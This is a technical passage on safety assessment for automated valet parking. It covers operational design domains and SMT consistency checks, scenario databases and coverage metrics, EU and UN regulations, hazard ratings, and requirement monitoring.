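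OpenODD does not prescribe a taxonomy. Iggulden (2026) reports in *Interoperability and cross‑domain collaboration take center stage at ASAM’s Technical Seminar 2026* that Volkswagen uses it with its own taxonomy for automated vans in tests in Hamburg, Munich, Oslo and Austin. Because companies can define their own terms, one may measure a lane between its painted lines and another between the pillars, and both can write valid files with an attribute named "lane width". A program can read both files, but it cannot compare them correctly until somebody has noticed the difference.

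### From YAML to a solver's answer

Once an ODD is in a machine-readable form, a program can check it for contradictions. Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, present a tool that does this, with a parking-assistance system as the example. The work runs as follows:

1. The user writes the ODD in YAML as named modules. In the example, one module lists supported conditions (a parking area longer than 12 metres, on a curve). Another lists unsupported ones (a puddle or snow on the surface, together with a location on the shoulder or partly in the car's lane). A top-level module demands the supported conditions and excludes the unsupported ones.
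2. The tool translates the modules into propositional logic, for people to review: (length > 12 ∧ curve) ∧ ¬((puddle ∨ snow) ∧ (shoulder ∨ partly in lane)).
3. It also translates the YAML directly into SMT-LIB, the input language of programs called SMT solvers. Such a solver searches for values that make a set of formulas true, and it can reason about numbers as well as about true and false.
4. The user can add a current situation, also in YAML. In the example, the length is 13 metres, the area is on a curve, snow covers the surface and the location is the shoulder.
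5. The solver, Z3, returns SAT if some values satisfy everything at once and UNSAT if none do.

The answer shows whether the ODD is consistent or, when a situation is included, whether that situation fits the ODD. The example returns UNSAT because snow on the shoulder is an unsupported condition. The formula allows snow anywhere except on the shoulder or partly in the car's lane, because the module joins surface and location with "and". A reviewer could easily miss this in the YAML, where the surface and location lists appear one below the other. The parking ODD of Esen and Liao, by contrast, excludes snow on the lanes.

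A contradiction can arise when two people write different modules. Suppose an engineer describes a particular garage, which has two-way lanes no wider than 4.5 metres, and a colleague adds the rule from ODD-03 as an exclusion:

```
garage_lanes:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    two_way: true
    lane_width: <= 4.5 m
too_narrow:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    two_way: true
    lane_width: < 5 m
parking_odd:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    - garage_lanes
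  EXCLUDE_OR:
    - too_narrow
```

In SMT-LIB, where each operator comes before the things it applies to, this becomes:

```
(declare-const two_way Bool)
(declare-const lane_width Real)
(define-fun garage_lanes () Bool
  (and two_way (<= lane_width 4.5)))
(define-fun too_narrow () Bool
  (and two_way (< lane_width 5.0)))
(define-fun parking_odd () Bool
  (and garage_lanes (not too_narrow)))
(assert parking_odd)
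(check-sat)
```

`garage_lanes` requires `two_way` to be true and the width to be at most 4.5 metres. With two-way traffic, `too_narrow` is false only if the width is at least 5 metres. No width meets both conditions, so the solver returns UNSAT. If the user asserts `garage_lanes` alone, the solver returns SAT, so the fault is in the combination of the two modules.

The check finds only contradictions that leave the ODD empty. If the engineer had left out the line about two-way traffic, the solver would have returned SAT, with a one-way lane as its solution. The ODD would be consistent but useless in this garage. A team can catch this mistake by also checking situations that the ODD is supposed to include. If they added "two-way traffic" as the situation, the solver would return UNSAT.

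When a measurement is missing, SAT means only that the car could be inside its ODD. If the car in the example cannot identify the surface, and the situation therefore omits it, the solver may assume a dry one and return SAT. To establish that the car is inside its ODD, the user has to combine the situation with the negation of the ODD and get UNSAT, which means that no possible surface would put the car outside. When the situation gives a value for every attribute, the two tests always agree.

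Rafie and colleagues checked up to 5,000 situations against a small ODD and one with 1,000 variables, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. They also ran 145 tests that compare the tool's output with the expected translation, but these tests cannot show whether the YAML expresses what its writer meant.

### Obstacles, unseen conditions and boundaries

Suppose someone has left a shopping trolley in a lane that meets all six parking entries. Whether the car is still within its ODD depends on how the team treats things the ODD does not mention. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, anything unmentioned is allowed, so the car is still within its ODD and must handle the trolley. Under a restrictive rule, the trolley would put the car outside its ODD, but the car would have to detect the trolley to determine this. Esen and Liao's detector missed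 animals that no wording of the ODD would have helped it recognise. The permissive reading is safer because the safety goal still covers a collision with the trolley. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will list everything a car may meet, and therefore calls for fallback manoeuvres.

The car cannot detect some of the listed conditions. Shakeri's example is smoke, for which a car may have no detector. In a car park, a thin film of ice is more likely. The team can replace such a condition with one that the car can measure, such as an air temperature above 3 °C, though this also rules out driving on cold, dry days. Alternatively, sensors in the building can measure the condition, which the EU regulation allows for valet parking systems. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) describes a similar choice for weather between raindrop size, which relates more directly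 to what happens in a sensor, and visibility, which is easier to understand and more likely to appear in forecasts.

Conditions can also change during a manoeuvre. For example, the lights may fail while the car is reversing into a bay. Khastgir lists three responses: a minimal risk manoeuvre that brings the car to a stable stop, a degraded mode with reduced performance, or a request for a person to take over. The third is unavailable in valet parking because nobody is on board. Stopping at once is simple, but it may leave the car across a dark lane in front of other drivers. Finishing the manoeuvre at walking pace may be less risky if the remaining sensors can support it.

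The car may also brake less well just after crossing the boundary. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, it needs 4 metres to stop from full speed. A collision within those 4 metres happens outside the ODD, so the safety goal again does not cover it. The team can close this gap by extending the goal to the whole fallback manoeuvre, until the car stops. ISO also calls for developers to test scenarios at the boundary and beyond.

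### What other people do

An ODD can limit where and when the car drives, but not how other people behave. Esen and Liao expect other drivers to exceed the 10 km/h limit and require the system to deal with them.

Sources differ on whether behaviour belongs in an ODD. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* includes traffic laws and social norms. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, notes that some approaches include the behaviour of other road users and others omit it. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal to the UN group on automated driving, corrects a draft on the grounds that an ODD does not define traffic behaviour.

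An example in Shakeri's paper shows why it is risky to mix properties of the road with assumptions about behaviour. His sample ODD, in words, restricts a system to motorways where pedestrians are prohibited, but the formal version requires that no pedestrian is present. If a driver gets out of a broken-down car and steps onto the road, the automated car is still within its ODD under the plain-language version and must avoid him, whereas under the formal version it has left its ODD. Connected Places Catapult makes the same distinction for cyclists and recommends caution, since a ban on cycling does not reliably mean that there are no cyclists. An ODD can safely refer to the ban, which is a property of the road. Assumptions about what people will do belong with the requirements, where others can see and challenge them.

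### Whether a narrow ODD makes safety too easy to claim

Critics can object that the manufacturer writes the ODD and can therefore exclude conditions the car handles badly. This objection is logically sound, because "no collision within the ODD" is a claim about every combination of conditions in the ODD, and removing combinations can only make it easier to satisfy. An ODD with a contradiction, like the one for the garage with narrow lanes, contains no combinations, so any safety claim about it is true.

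Regulators respond partly by setting the standard of comparison. The EU regulation treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than with a human driver in comparable services and situations within the ODD. A manufacturer that restricts its car to empty, well-lit garages must therefore compare it with people parking in the same conditions, where collisions are rare. UN News (2026) reports that the global rules a UN forum adopted in June 2026 require automated systems to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the draft required manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users, and to monitor the system in service.

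ISO also wants the developer, before deployment, to compare the ODD with the needs of the people who will use the system. For example, a parking system whose ODD excluded pedestrians would have to stop on almost every trip through a busy garage.

These replies work against broad exclusions but less well against a narrow one written to cover a known weakness. Suppose the manufacturer excluded "pedestrians hidden behind other pedestrians". The car would seldom leave its ODD, so the operator might not notice the exclusion, and the accident in the hidden-pedestrian scenario would no longer count against the safety goal. But the car cannot monitor this condition, because it can detect the second pedestrian only when he comes into view, possibly too late to stop. An exclusion should therefore be allowed only if the car or the garage can detect the excluded situation in time and the car can still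 reach a safe stop when it occurs. Snow on the top deck can meet both conditions, given a suitable sensor and a low enough speed.

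## Scenario databases and what they cover

A scenario database is a searchable collection of labelled traffic situations. Teams use it to find situations that belong to a given ODD and to choose tests, and regulators increasingly ask how well those tests cover the ODD.

### What an entry contains

An entry usually describes a scenario category, meaning all the situations that fit one description, such as "one pedestrian hides another, who then walks into the lane". The table shows what an entry for this category could contain, with illustrative numbers.

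| Field | Example for the hidden pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The constraints and the six parameters |
| Parameter distributions | B's walking speed averages 1.3 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, and so on for the other parameters |
| Frequency | 40 occurrences in 20,000 recorded trips |
| Tags | Car park, one-way lane, pedestrians, blocked view, dry or wet floor |
| Source | Ceiling cameras in two garages |
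| Map | Lanes, bays and pillars of both garages |
| Validity checks | A hides B when B steps out; nobody starts inside a parked car |

A logical scenario's range of 0.5 to 2.0 metres per second only shows that B may shuffle or walk briskly, while a distribution shows how often people do either. Some parameters also depend on one another. If drivers slow down in narrow lanes, a program that draws speed and lane width separately will produce too many fast cars in narrow lanes. The database should therefore store how such parameters vary together.

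*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes how to use such a database for safety assessment. The paper treats the scenarios as independent of the technology in the car, so that one database can serve many manufacturers. The hidden pedestrian is hard to fit to this rule, because whether A hides B depends on where the camera is. A second camera near one headlight, for example, might see past A. The entry can stay independent of the car if it stores only the pedestrians' positions and sizes and a program checks the view for each car.

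### Two ways to fill a database

Experts can work out scenarios from what they know about hazards, rules and accident types. An annex to the European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles illustrates one method, which is to list the objects in the ODD and combine each with what it might do. Its examples include animals and shopping carts that stand in the lane or move into it. A team using this list for the parking system would have had a scenario with a dog before any camera recorded a dog. But the list doesn't show how often dogs walk through car parks.

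Recorded drives can supply the frequencies of scenarios and their parameter values. A program tracks every road user in the recording and cuts the drive into short segments. It checks each segment against the conditions of a category, such as a pedestrian entering the lane less than 10 metres ahead of the car. When a segment matches, the program measures its parameters, such as the pedestrian's walking speed, and adds the values to the distributions.

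Suppose a hidden pedestrian is found in 40 of 20,000 parking trips. The estimated frequency is 2 per 1,000 trips, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 2.7. With only 4 cases, the estimate would be 0.2 per 1,000, and the upper end of the interval would be more than nine times the lower end. Frequency estimates are therefore least certain for rare situations, which often matter most for safety.

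The calculation also requires continuous recording. If cars upload only the moments when they brake hard, the database may contain many hidden pedestrians but no count of the trips without one. Accident records similarly omit the drivers who stopped in time. Camera position also matters, because a camera on the car cannot record B while A is in the way, and the program has to infer where B was. A ceiling camera may record both people throughout.

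### A query from ODD to test

Suppose that a manufacturer wants tests for a one-way garage, using the parking ODD. The database's entry for hidden pedestrians includes recordings from streets as well as car parks, with car speeds up to 14 metres per second and lanes 2.5 to 6 metres wide. Following the route that Op den Camp and de Gelder outline, a query could work like this:

1. The team translates the ODD into tags (car park, one-way lane, no snow or ice) and limits (speed at most 2.8 metres per second, lane width at least 3 metres).
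2. The program keeps every category that can occur within the ODD. Motorway lane changes drop out. The hidden pedestrian stays, even if some of the recordings show icy streets, because it can also happen on a dry floor.
3. The program cuts the ranges to the ODD, so that the speed now ends at 2.8 metres per second and the lane width starts at 3 metres. It rescales the distributions to make the remaining probabilities add up to one.
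4. It draws concrete scenarios from these distributions and discards those that fail the validity checks. With the evenly drawn values used earlier, only about one draw in six kept B hidden, so 1,000 usable scenarios would take about 6,000 draws.
5. The team adds pass and fail criteria and stores the query with the results so that others can repeat it.

Missing tags can cause trouble in step 2. If an entry has no surface tag, a program that requires a matching tag will drop it, and the team will never learn that it existed. It is safer to keep such entries and have somebody check them.

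Step 3 can leave very little data. If the entry contains 600 recordings but the car drove slower than 2.8 metres per second in only 30 of them, the rescaled distributions depend on those 30. Many of those may come from traffic jams, where people walk between barely moving cars. These people may behave differently from people in a garage, even though every value is within the ODD.

Testers often select the scenarios that are most difficult for the system. Op den Camp and de Gelder recommend including common ones as well, to learn how the system performs across its whole ODD. A self-parking car that stops for every hidden pedestrian could still brake needlessly for people walking beside the lane, and testing only difficult cases would not reveal this.

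### Existing databases and shared access

Op den Camp and de Gelder name four databases. StreetWise belongs to TNO, the Dutch research organisation where they both work, and draws mainly on recorded driving. Safety Pool comes from the University of Warwick and also contains scenarios written by experts. ADScene is French, and scenario.center comes from Aachen, whose technical university took part in PEGASUS.

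According to Op den Camp and de Gelder, organisations usually collect scenarios from one region or country and store them in their own format, often for one application. Even the sizes of these databases are hard to compare, because one may count every concrete scenario separately while another stores a single category from which a program can draw a million concrete scenarios.

The EU project SUNRISE developed a federation layer that gives users one point of access to several databases. Each database keeps its own structure and needs only an interface to the layer. The project SYNERGIES is extending this into what Op den Camp and de Gelder describe as an EU-wide scenario dataspace. SYNERGIES is also adding measures of how representative and complete a selection of scenarios is, and tools that document each search so others can reconstruct it.

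Sharing helps with rare situations, but pooled data can be misleading when databases overlap. Suppose two databases contain the same 20,000 parking trips. A program that adds the two databases together will count 80 hidden pedestrians in 40,000 trips. The frequency remains 2 per 1,000, but the confidence interval shrinks even though nobody has observed anything new. The federation layer therefore has to trace entries back to their original recordings.

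### The UN test method and the EU's parking rules

The UN's framework for assessing automated vehicles is the New Assessment/Test Method (NATM). The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its master document in June 2021 as a reference for its working groups (GlobalAutoRegs, *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM)*, 2021). NATM combines tests in simulation, on a track and on public roads with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and with monitoring after release. Op den Camp and de Gelder point out that the UN working party provides no methods or tools for putting NATM into practice, and they propose scenario databases as the source of the tests.

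How test results show compliance depends on the requirement. For a minimum following distance, the manufacturer can present a table of test cases with a pass or fail for each. For a rule that the system must cause no "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions, the manufacturer also has to justify what counts as foreseeable and preventable. It can use how often situations occur in a scenario database to establish which are foreseeable, and compare the system with a competent human driver to establish which collisions are preventable.

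EU law sets some limits directly. The European Commission's 2022 regulation contains a minimum set of scenarios, which apply wherever they are relevant to the ODD. If a vehicle or person moves into the car's lane, the car must avoid a collision when the time to collision (TTC) is at least

TTC = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2.

Here v is the relative speed and β is the car's deceleration, which the regulation sets at 6 metres per second squared for most vehicles. The delay before the brakes act, ρ, is 0.1 seconds, and the time they take to reach full force, τ, is 0.3 seconds. At a relative speed of 2.5 metres per second, the limit is 0.46 seconds.

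In the concrete scenario with the hidden pedestrian, B reaches the point where this rule begins to apply, 30 centimetres into the lane, 0.3 seconds after stepping out. The car then has 1.1 seconds left, so on timing alone it would have to avoid him. But the rule covers only people who were visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, and A was still hiding B when B stepped out. Another clause requires a car that hits a pedestrian who was hidden from view to reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h, which a car driving at 9 km/h cannot do. According to the 2022 text, the parameters might need adapting for car parks, but it gives no new values.

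*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) replaced these limits for valet parking in March 2026. A parking car must now avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or are in its path. No moving car can meet this requirement literally, because somebody can always step out too close to it. With the braking values above, a car needs 1.15 metres to stop from 2.5 metres per second and 7.9 metres from 30 km/h, the highest speed the amendment allows. In practice, the car has to slow down where its view is blocked. The amendment separately requires it to adapt its speed in anticipation.

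The amendment also lists basic tests, which the manufacturer selects and adapts to the ODD. They include moving objects that cross the car's path from a hidden position, covered sensors and a lost radio connection to the garage. In one test, the "smallest relevant object" appears in up to eight places, such as behind a curve or on a ramp. The amendment defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and lets the manufacturer specify it. A manufacturer whose system fails to detect toddlers could therefore specify a larger child. The approval authority can prevent this because it sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand further scenarios from the ODD. The 2022 regulation also calls for special attention to children and prams.

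### The UN regulation on automated driving

The global rules that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 include draft regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July that they had six months to object, so the regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027.

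The drafts rely more on safety management, the manufacturer's safety argument and monitoring after release than on fixed tests and pass criteria, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. The coverage clauses follow the same approach. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, quotes several of them in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. Manufacturers must explain how they select scenarios and which methods, metrics and targets they use to determine "reasonable ODD coverage". Assessors then judge the combined coverage of the simulated, track and road tests.

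Foretellix concludes that distance driven does not count as evidence under the regulation, but the quoted clauses do not support this, because road tests contribute to the combined coverage. The clauses set no numerical target and do not refer to an official database. Balcombe (2020), in *Certification of AVs*, had presented a different plan, which would have required manufacturers to simulate every ODD-relevant scenario in a database. The regulation's newer approach gives manufacturers more freedom but makes their coverage figures difficult to compare.

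Some details remain unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a British paper from September that found some requirements have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. A new workshop on applying the regulation first met in October.

### Measuring coverage

Coverage is a fraction, and the result depends on what a team counts:

- Category coverage is the share of the scenario categories relevant to the ODD in which the team has run at least one test.
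- Parameter coverage is the share of the possible values, or combinations of values, that the tests have reached within a category.
- ODD coverage is the share of the combinations of ODD conditions, such as lane type, surface and lighting, in which tests have taken place.

If a team divides each of the six parking parameters into ten intervals, a thousand runs can reach at most 0.1% of the million possible combinations. But the six parameters form only 15 pairs, each with 100 combinations of intervals, for a total of 1,500. A thousand runs drawn uniformly at random have about a 94% chance of reaching all 1,500. The team could therefore correctly report parameter coverage for the same runs as 0.1% or 100%, depending on whether it counts combinations of all six parameters or of two at a time.

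Tests can also score highly on separate coverage measures and still miss combinations of conditions. For example, a team might run its pedestrian tests only in bright light and all its tests in the dark on empty lanes. The results would include every category and every lighting condition, but the car would never have been tested with a pedestrian in the dark.

The quoted UN text lets teams measure coverage by the scenarios they put into a test or by the abilities the car demonstrates in it. If a cautious car stops too early to trigger B, the file still counts towards coverage of the inputs, but the run provides no evidence about how the car responds to B.

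ISO 34505, which BSI published as the British standard *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025), gives a procedure for turning scenarios into test cases. Its scope includes coverage of requirements and of the operational domain, and how frequent, critical and complex each scenario is.

### Sorting recorded drives with a tree

To measure category coverage on recorded drives, a team needs a fixed list of categories and a program that assigns each recording to one of them. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) presents such a program for city driving. It defines features of a drive as formulas in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time. For example, a car counts as driving through a junction if it is on one for at least 80% of the moments in the recorded segment. A pedestrian counts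 as crossing if, at some moment, they are in the car's lane and no more than 10 metres ahead.

The features form a tree, and the program evaluates a lower feature only if the one above it holds. A small tree for the parking system could have three branches: lane type (one-way or two-way), lighting (bright, dim or dark) and, optionally, a crossing pedestrian. The pedestrian feature has two optional features below it, "hidden" and "child". A crossing pedestrian can therefore take four forms, and having no pedestrian is a fifth possibility, so the tree has 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 classes. Without the hierarchy, the three yes-or-no features about pedestrians would produce eight combinations instead of five, and 48 classes in total. The additional 18 would include hidden pedestrians in segments without a pedestrian.

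Scenario class coverage is the number of classes found in the recordings divided by the number the tree allows. Schallau and colleagues recorded 100 simulated runs of five minutes each, with up to 200 vehicles and 30 pedestrians. They analysed each run with every vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle and obtained 113,767 segments. The table gives the coverage for different parts of the tree.

| Features in the tree | Coverage |
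|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and traffic signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Crossing pedestrians in all these surroundings | Over 90% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads and other road users together | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

The first row reached 100% after 12,233 segments, while the full tree still had 3,702 unseen classes at the end. About three-quarters of the segments fell into 15 of the 175 classes observed for roads and other road users together, so more driving of the same kind would mostly have added segments to those 15.

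The missing classes can show a team where to look next. A list of 3,702 classes is too long to be useful, so Schallau and colleagues also searched for pairs of features that never occurred together. One pair was a yield sign with heavy traffic. The only junction with a yield sign in the three simulated towns was on a quiet side road. A team could respond by adding a busier junction to the map.

The 26% figure is hard to interpret because the tree may allow classes that cannot occur in reality. Schallau and colleagues did not try to exclude all of these and regard the number of classes as an upper bound. They also used exact position data from the simulator, whereas real recordings contain tracking errors. Their 1,104 hours of driving are not independent observations, because they come from little more than eight hours of simulated traffic seen from many cars. This overlap is not a problem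 for finding classes, but treating the hours as independent would make frequency estimates look far more certain than they are.

### From coverage to a safety claim

Balcombe expects a system that has been validated with sufficient coverage to react effectively in unknown scenarios too. The argument is roughly that the database covers the ODD and the system passes its tests, so the system is safe in the ODD. It depends on four premises:

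- A system that passes at the sampled values also passes at the values in between.
- Situations in the same category are similar enough for some to represent the others.
- The recordings are representative of what happens in the ODD.
- The database contains every kind of situation that the car will meet.

Statistics can replace the premise about sampled values with a weaker one. If n concrete scenarios are drawn at random from the distributions and all pass, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of such scenarios would fail, by the same reasoning as the 3/λ rule for distance. Unlike testing a grid of values, this does not depend on the smoothness assumption, but it only bounds the failure rate and does not show that the car always passes.

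Op den Camp and de Gelder use this kind of reasoning to estimate the overall risk. For each category, they multiply how often it occurs, how likely it is to end in a crash and how severe the crash would be, and add up the results:

risk = f₁p₁s₁ + f₂p₂s₂ + …

Suppose that a hidden pedestrian occurs in 2 of every 1,000 trips, and that the car has passed 3,000 random tests of this scenario without a crash. The crash probability per encounter is then below 0.1%, which allows up to 2 crashes per million trips. In a garage with 500 trips a day, that could mean a crash about every three years. After 300,000 passes, the limit would be one crash in about 270 years. At 30 seconds a run, a thousand simulators could complete these tests in two and a half hours, whereas meeting 300,000 hidden pedestrians in real garages would take about 150 million trips. However, the results depend on how well the simulator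 matches reality. If the real detector misses one hidden pedestrian in 10,000 because of reflections that the simulator does not reproduce, more simulated runs will not reveal the problem.

The similarity of situations within a category is harder to establish. It depends heavily on the choice of features: Schallau and colleagues found that the same drives produced 100% coverage with a coarse tree and 26% with a detailed one. A parking system could pass thousands of tests with adults and fail with children if the category does not distinguish between them. Adding the distinction helps, but each independent yes-or-no feature doubles the number of classes. Teams can limit this growth by covering all pairs of features instead of all combinations, but this can miss failures that require three features at once, such as a hidden child in the dark.

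Teams can partly correct for biased recordings by giving some of them more weight. Suppose 1% of the pedestrians recorded in an office garage are children, but the car will operate at a shopping centre where the figure is 15%. The team can give each recorded child fifteen times its original share of the total. If the database contains 600 pedestrians, though, 15% of the estimate then depends on only six children. Weighting cannot help at all if the database contains no children. This is one reason the European Commission advises manufacturers not to limit the parameters of critical scenarios to values already found in databases.

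Statistics help least with kinds of situation that are missing from the database. The Good–Turing method estimates how often such situations occur from the number of categories that appear exactly once. If four categories each appear in only one of 20,000 trips, the chance that the next trip brings a new category is about 4 in 20,000. This estimate assumes that future trips resemble the recorded ones, and it does not measure how dangerous the new situations are.

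The European Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative limit for comparable transport services. A 200-metre parking trip at 10 km/h lasts 72 seconds, so the limit allows 2 deaths per billion trips. Even if all of these deaths occurred in new situations, at most about one in 100,000 such situations could end in a death. A car this slow may well meet that limit, but the evidence would come from its speed and brakes, not from the database.

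VVM (2023), the German project on urban traffic, acknowledges that its arguments for covering the ODD with scenarios are not fully formalised. The UN rules add monitoring after release, which can reveal situations missing from the database, but only after at least one car has had to handle them without prior testing.

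## Safety requirements and the monitors that check them

A scenario database supplies situations, but a test also needs a requirement to judge the result against. Safety requirements usually start from a hazard, such as a car failing to detect a pedestrian. Engineers turn the hazard into a safety goal for the whole vehicle, then divide that goal into requirements for the vehicle's components.

### From a hazard to a safety goal

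Schönemann (2019), in *Safety Requirements and Distribution of Functions for Automated Valet Parking*, a doctoral thesis from the ENABLE-S3 project, worked through these steps for parking garages. He split the service into scenarios, such as handing over the car or driving to a bay, and listed what could go wrong in each. He then rated every hazard on the three scales of ISO 26262:

- Severity (S1 to S3) is the extent of the harm.
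- Exposure (E1 to E4) is how often the situation arises.
- Controllability (C1 to C3) is how well the people involved can avoid the harm, with C3 the worst.

The sum of the three numbers determines the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). A sum of 10 gives level D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

| Hazard in the garage | Ratings | Level |
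|---|---|---|
| The garage sends a wrong map or path, and the car hits a person | S3, E4, C3 | D |
| The car does not detect a person and hits them | S2, E4, C3 | C |
| The car drives off the edge of a deck onto people | S3, E4, C1 | B |
| An undetected passenger gets out while the car is driving | S2, E4, C1 | A |

The ratings depend on judgement. The missed pedestrian is rated C3 because nobody is on board to brake, and S2 because Schönemann allows speeds up to 30 km/h. He rates low-speed collisions S1, so a car limited to 10 km/h might need only level B. His C1 rating for the deck is harder to defend. He chose it because barriers would hold the car back, but he defines controllability in terms of what people can do. With C3, this hazard would be at level D.

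For the missed pedestrian, the safety goal is to prevent collisions with people in the garage. Esen and Liao make an exception for a car at zero speed, but in practice this needs a small tolerance because a speed sensor rarely reads exactly zero.

Schönemann then divides the goal with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes. The car can hit somebody because it senses, plans or acts wrongly. It may misjudge a person's position, size or speed, overlook the person, or mistake them for something else. It may plan a path that leads to a collision, or plan a good one too late. When it acts, the steering, gears, accelerator or brakes may do something unintended. For each of these failures, Schönemann writes a requirement to prevent it.

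He calls the results necessary conditions, meaning that a safe parking service has to meet all of them. To secure the goal, a team also needs to show that nothing outside the list can cause a collision. The fault tree cannot show this because it contains only the causes that somebody thought of.

### The six parking requirements

Esen and Liao publish six requirements as examples from a longer list. D_safety, T_safety, T and the error tolerances are symbols without published values.

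| Requirement | Content | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| UC-AVP-01, object detector | Within D_safety of the car, identify pedestrians at the correct position (to within E_detect), with a large enough size and the correct velocity | Whether people hidden from the camera count |
| UC-AVP-02, localisation | Measure the car's position to within E_local | How this error combines with the others |
| UC-AVP-03, path planner | Compute a path that stays D_safety away from obstacles | What to do if no such path exists |
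| UC-AVP-04, trajectory tracker | Keep the car within a set distance of that path | The speed along the path |
| UC-AVP-05, emergency brake | Brake fully, at "at least −7 m/ss", if the detector reports a pedestrian within D_safety and the time to collision is below T_safety | How soon to brake, and for how long |
| UC-AVP-06, whole cycle | Compute one cycle of sensing, planning and acting in at most T seconds | The time the brakes need to respond |

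Meeting all six requirements would not ensure that the goal is met. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind another into the path of a car 1 metre away, which is driving at 2.8 metres per second. Schönemann allows 0.3 seconds for the system to respond and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to take hold. The car covers the metre in 0.36 seconds, so it hits the pedestrian before the brakes act, even though the detector, the planner and the brake may all have met their requirements. At 1.6 metres per second or less, the car would have stopped in time. None of the six requirements limits the car's speed near places where somebody could be hidden. Schönemann does include such a rule, which requires the system to slow down until it can meet its detection requirements. He also requires the system to detect objects hidden from the car's own view, which it could do with cameras in the garage.

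Small errors can also add up. Schönemann keeps a safety margin of 0.5 metres and requires the combined error along the direction of travel to stay below it. If the estimate of the pedestrian's position is off by 30 centimetres and the estimate of the car's own position by another 30, the combined error exceeds the margin. This can happen even when each component is within its tolerance, so a team has to set the tolerances together.

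The missing value of D_safety hides a bigger problem. For a pedestrian who is standing still, Schönemann's stopping distance is

D = v(τ_R + τ_B) + v²/(2a) + m,

where v is the car's speed, τ_R the system's response time, τ_B the delay of the brakes, a the deceleration and m the margin. With his delays and margin, a top speed of 2.8 metres per second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, D is about 2.5 metres. A pedestrian who walks towards the car at 1.3 metres per second adds another 1.2 metres. So D_safety has to be at least 2.5 metres for the emergency brake. But the path planner has to keep the same distance from obstacles, and the ODD allows bays only 2.3 metres wide. A 2-metre-wide car parked centrally in such a bay, between two neighbours of the same width, has 30 centimetres on each side. No single value of D_safety lets the car both brake in time and park. The obvious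 repair is to use two symbols, one for braking and one for clearance.

UC-AVP-05 also does not specify when the car may release its brakes. Suppose the team sets D_safety to 2.5 metres and T_safety to 0.88 seconds, the time the car needs to cover that distance at full speed. While the car brakes, its speed falls faster than the remaining distance does. At about 0.6 metres per second, half a metre from the pedestrian, the time to collision rises above 0.88 seconds again, and the requirement no longer applies. The car may then ease off the brakes and brake again a moment later. This need not cause a collision, but it means that engineers can comply with the requirement either by holding the brakes until the car stops or by releasing them early.

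### What "monitoring" can mean

Engineers use the word "monitor" for three kinds of tool that do different work. UC-AVP-05 can serve as an example for each:

- A requirement monitor examines the written requirements before any car drives. It could report that T_safety has no value.
- A specification monitor evaluates a formula on a trace, the record of one drive. It could report that the car slowed by only 5 metres per second squared when a pedestrian was too close.
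- A run-time monitor watches the car while it drives and can trigger a stop.

The last two overlap, since a program can evaluate a formula during the drive. According to the project report on CORDIS, formal specifications also help in the concept phase, because writing them makes the requirements more precise. A requirement monitor needs the fewest resources of the three, because it runs without a simulator or a car, but it cannot show whether the car meets the requirements.

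### Templates, an ontology and queries

The requirement monitor in the parking platform is RFT, a tool from the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki. It follows a method that Mokos and Katsaros (2020), in *A survey on the formalisation of system requirements and their validation*, describe in detail. An engineer does not write free sentences but fills in templates, called boilerplates. A boilerplate has a main clause, usually with a condition before it or a constraint after it. UC-AVP-05 could look like this:

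```
If <object: pedestrian> is <state: too close>,
<system: emergency brake> shall <function: apply> <item: full braking force>
within <quantity: time limit>.
```

The words outside the brackets are fixed. The engineer fills each slot with a term from an ontology, a store of defined concepts and the relations between them. The ontology may record, for example, that a system performs functions, that a function sends or receives items, and that a state belongs to a set of possible states. Stored queries then search the requirements for six kinds of problem. The parking examples below are illustrative.

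| Problem | What the query finds | Parking example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | An unfilled slot, or a concept that no other requirement specifies | The time limit for braking |
| Conflict | Different quantities or opposing words for the same subject | Two different top speeds |
| Underspecification | A general term that has more specific ones below it | "Obstacle", which could be a pillar or a person |
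| Noise | A term that the ontology does not define | "Sufficiently large" |
| Opacity | A concept with no relation to the subject | A brake requirement that refers to bay markings |
| Redundancy | Two requirements with the same meaning | One braking rule in two wordings |

The engineer corrects the requirements and runs the queries again. In one example, searching for missing information led Mokos and Katsaros to define the states "full" and "empty" for a data queue. In another, a satellite's power unit had to send measurements to ground control, and the tool warned that no requirement specified what ground control does with them. Similarly, the parking system's detector sends its object list to the emergency brake, so a requirement should specify how the brake handles a list that arrives late or empty.

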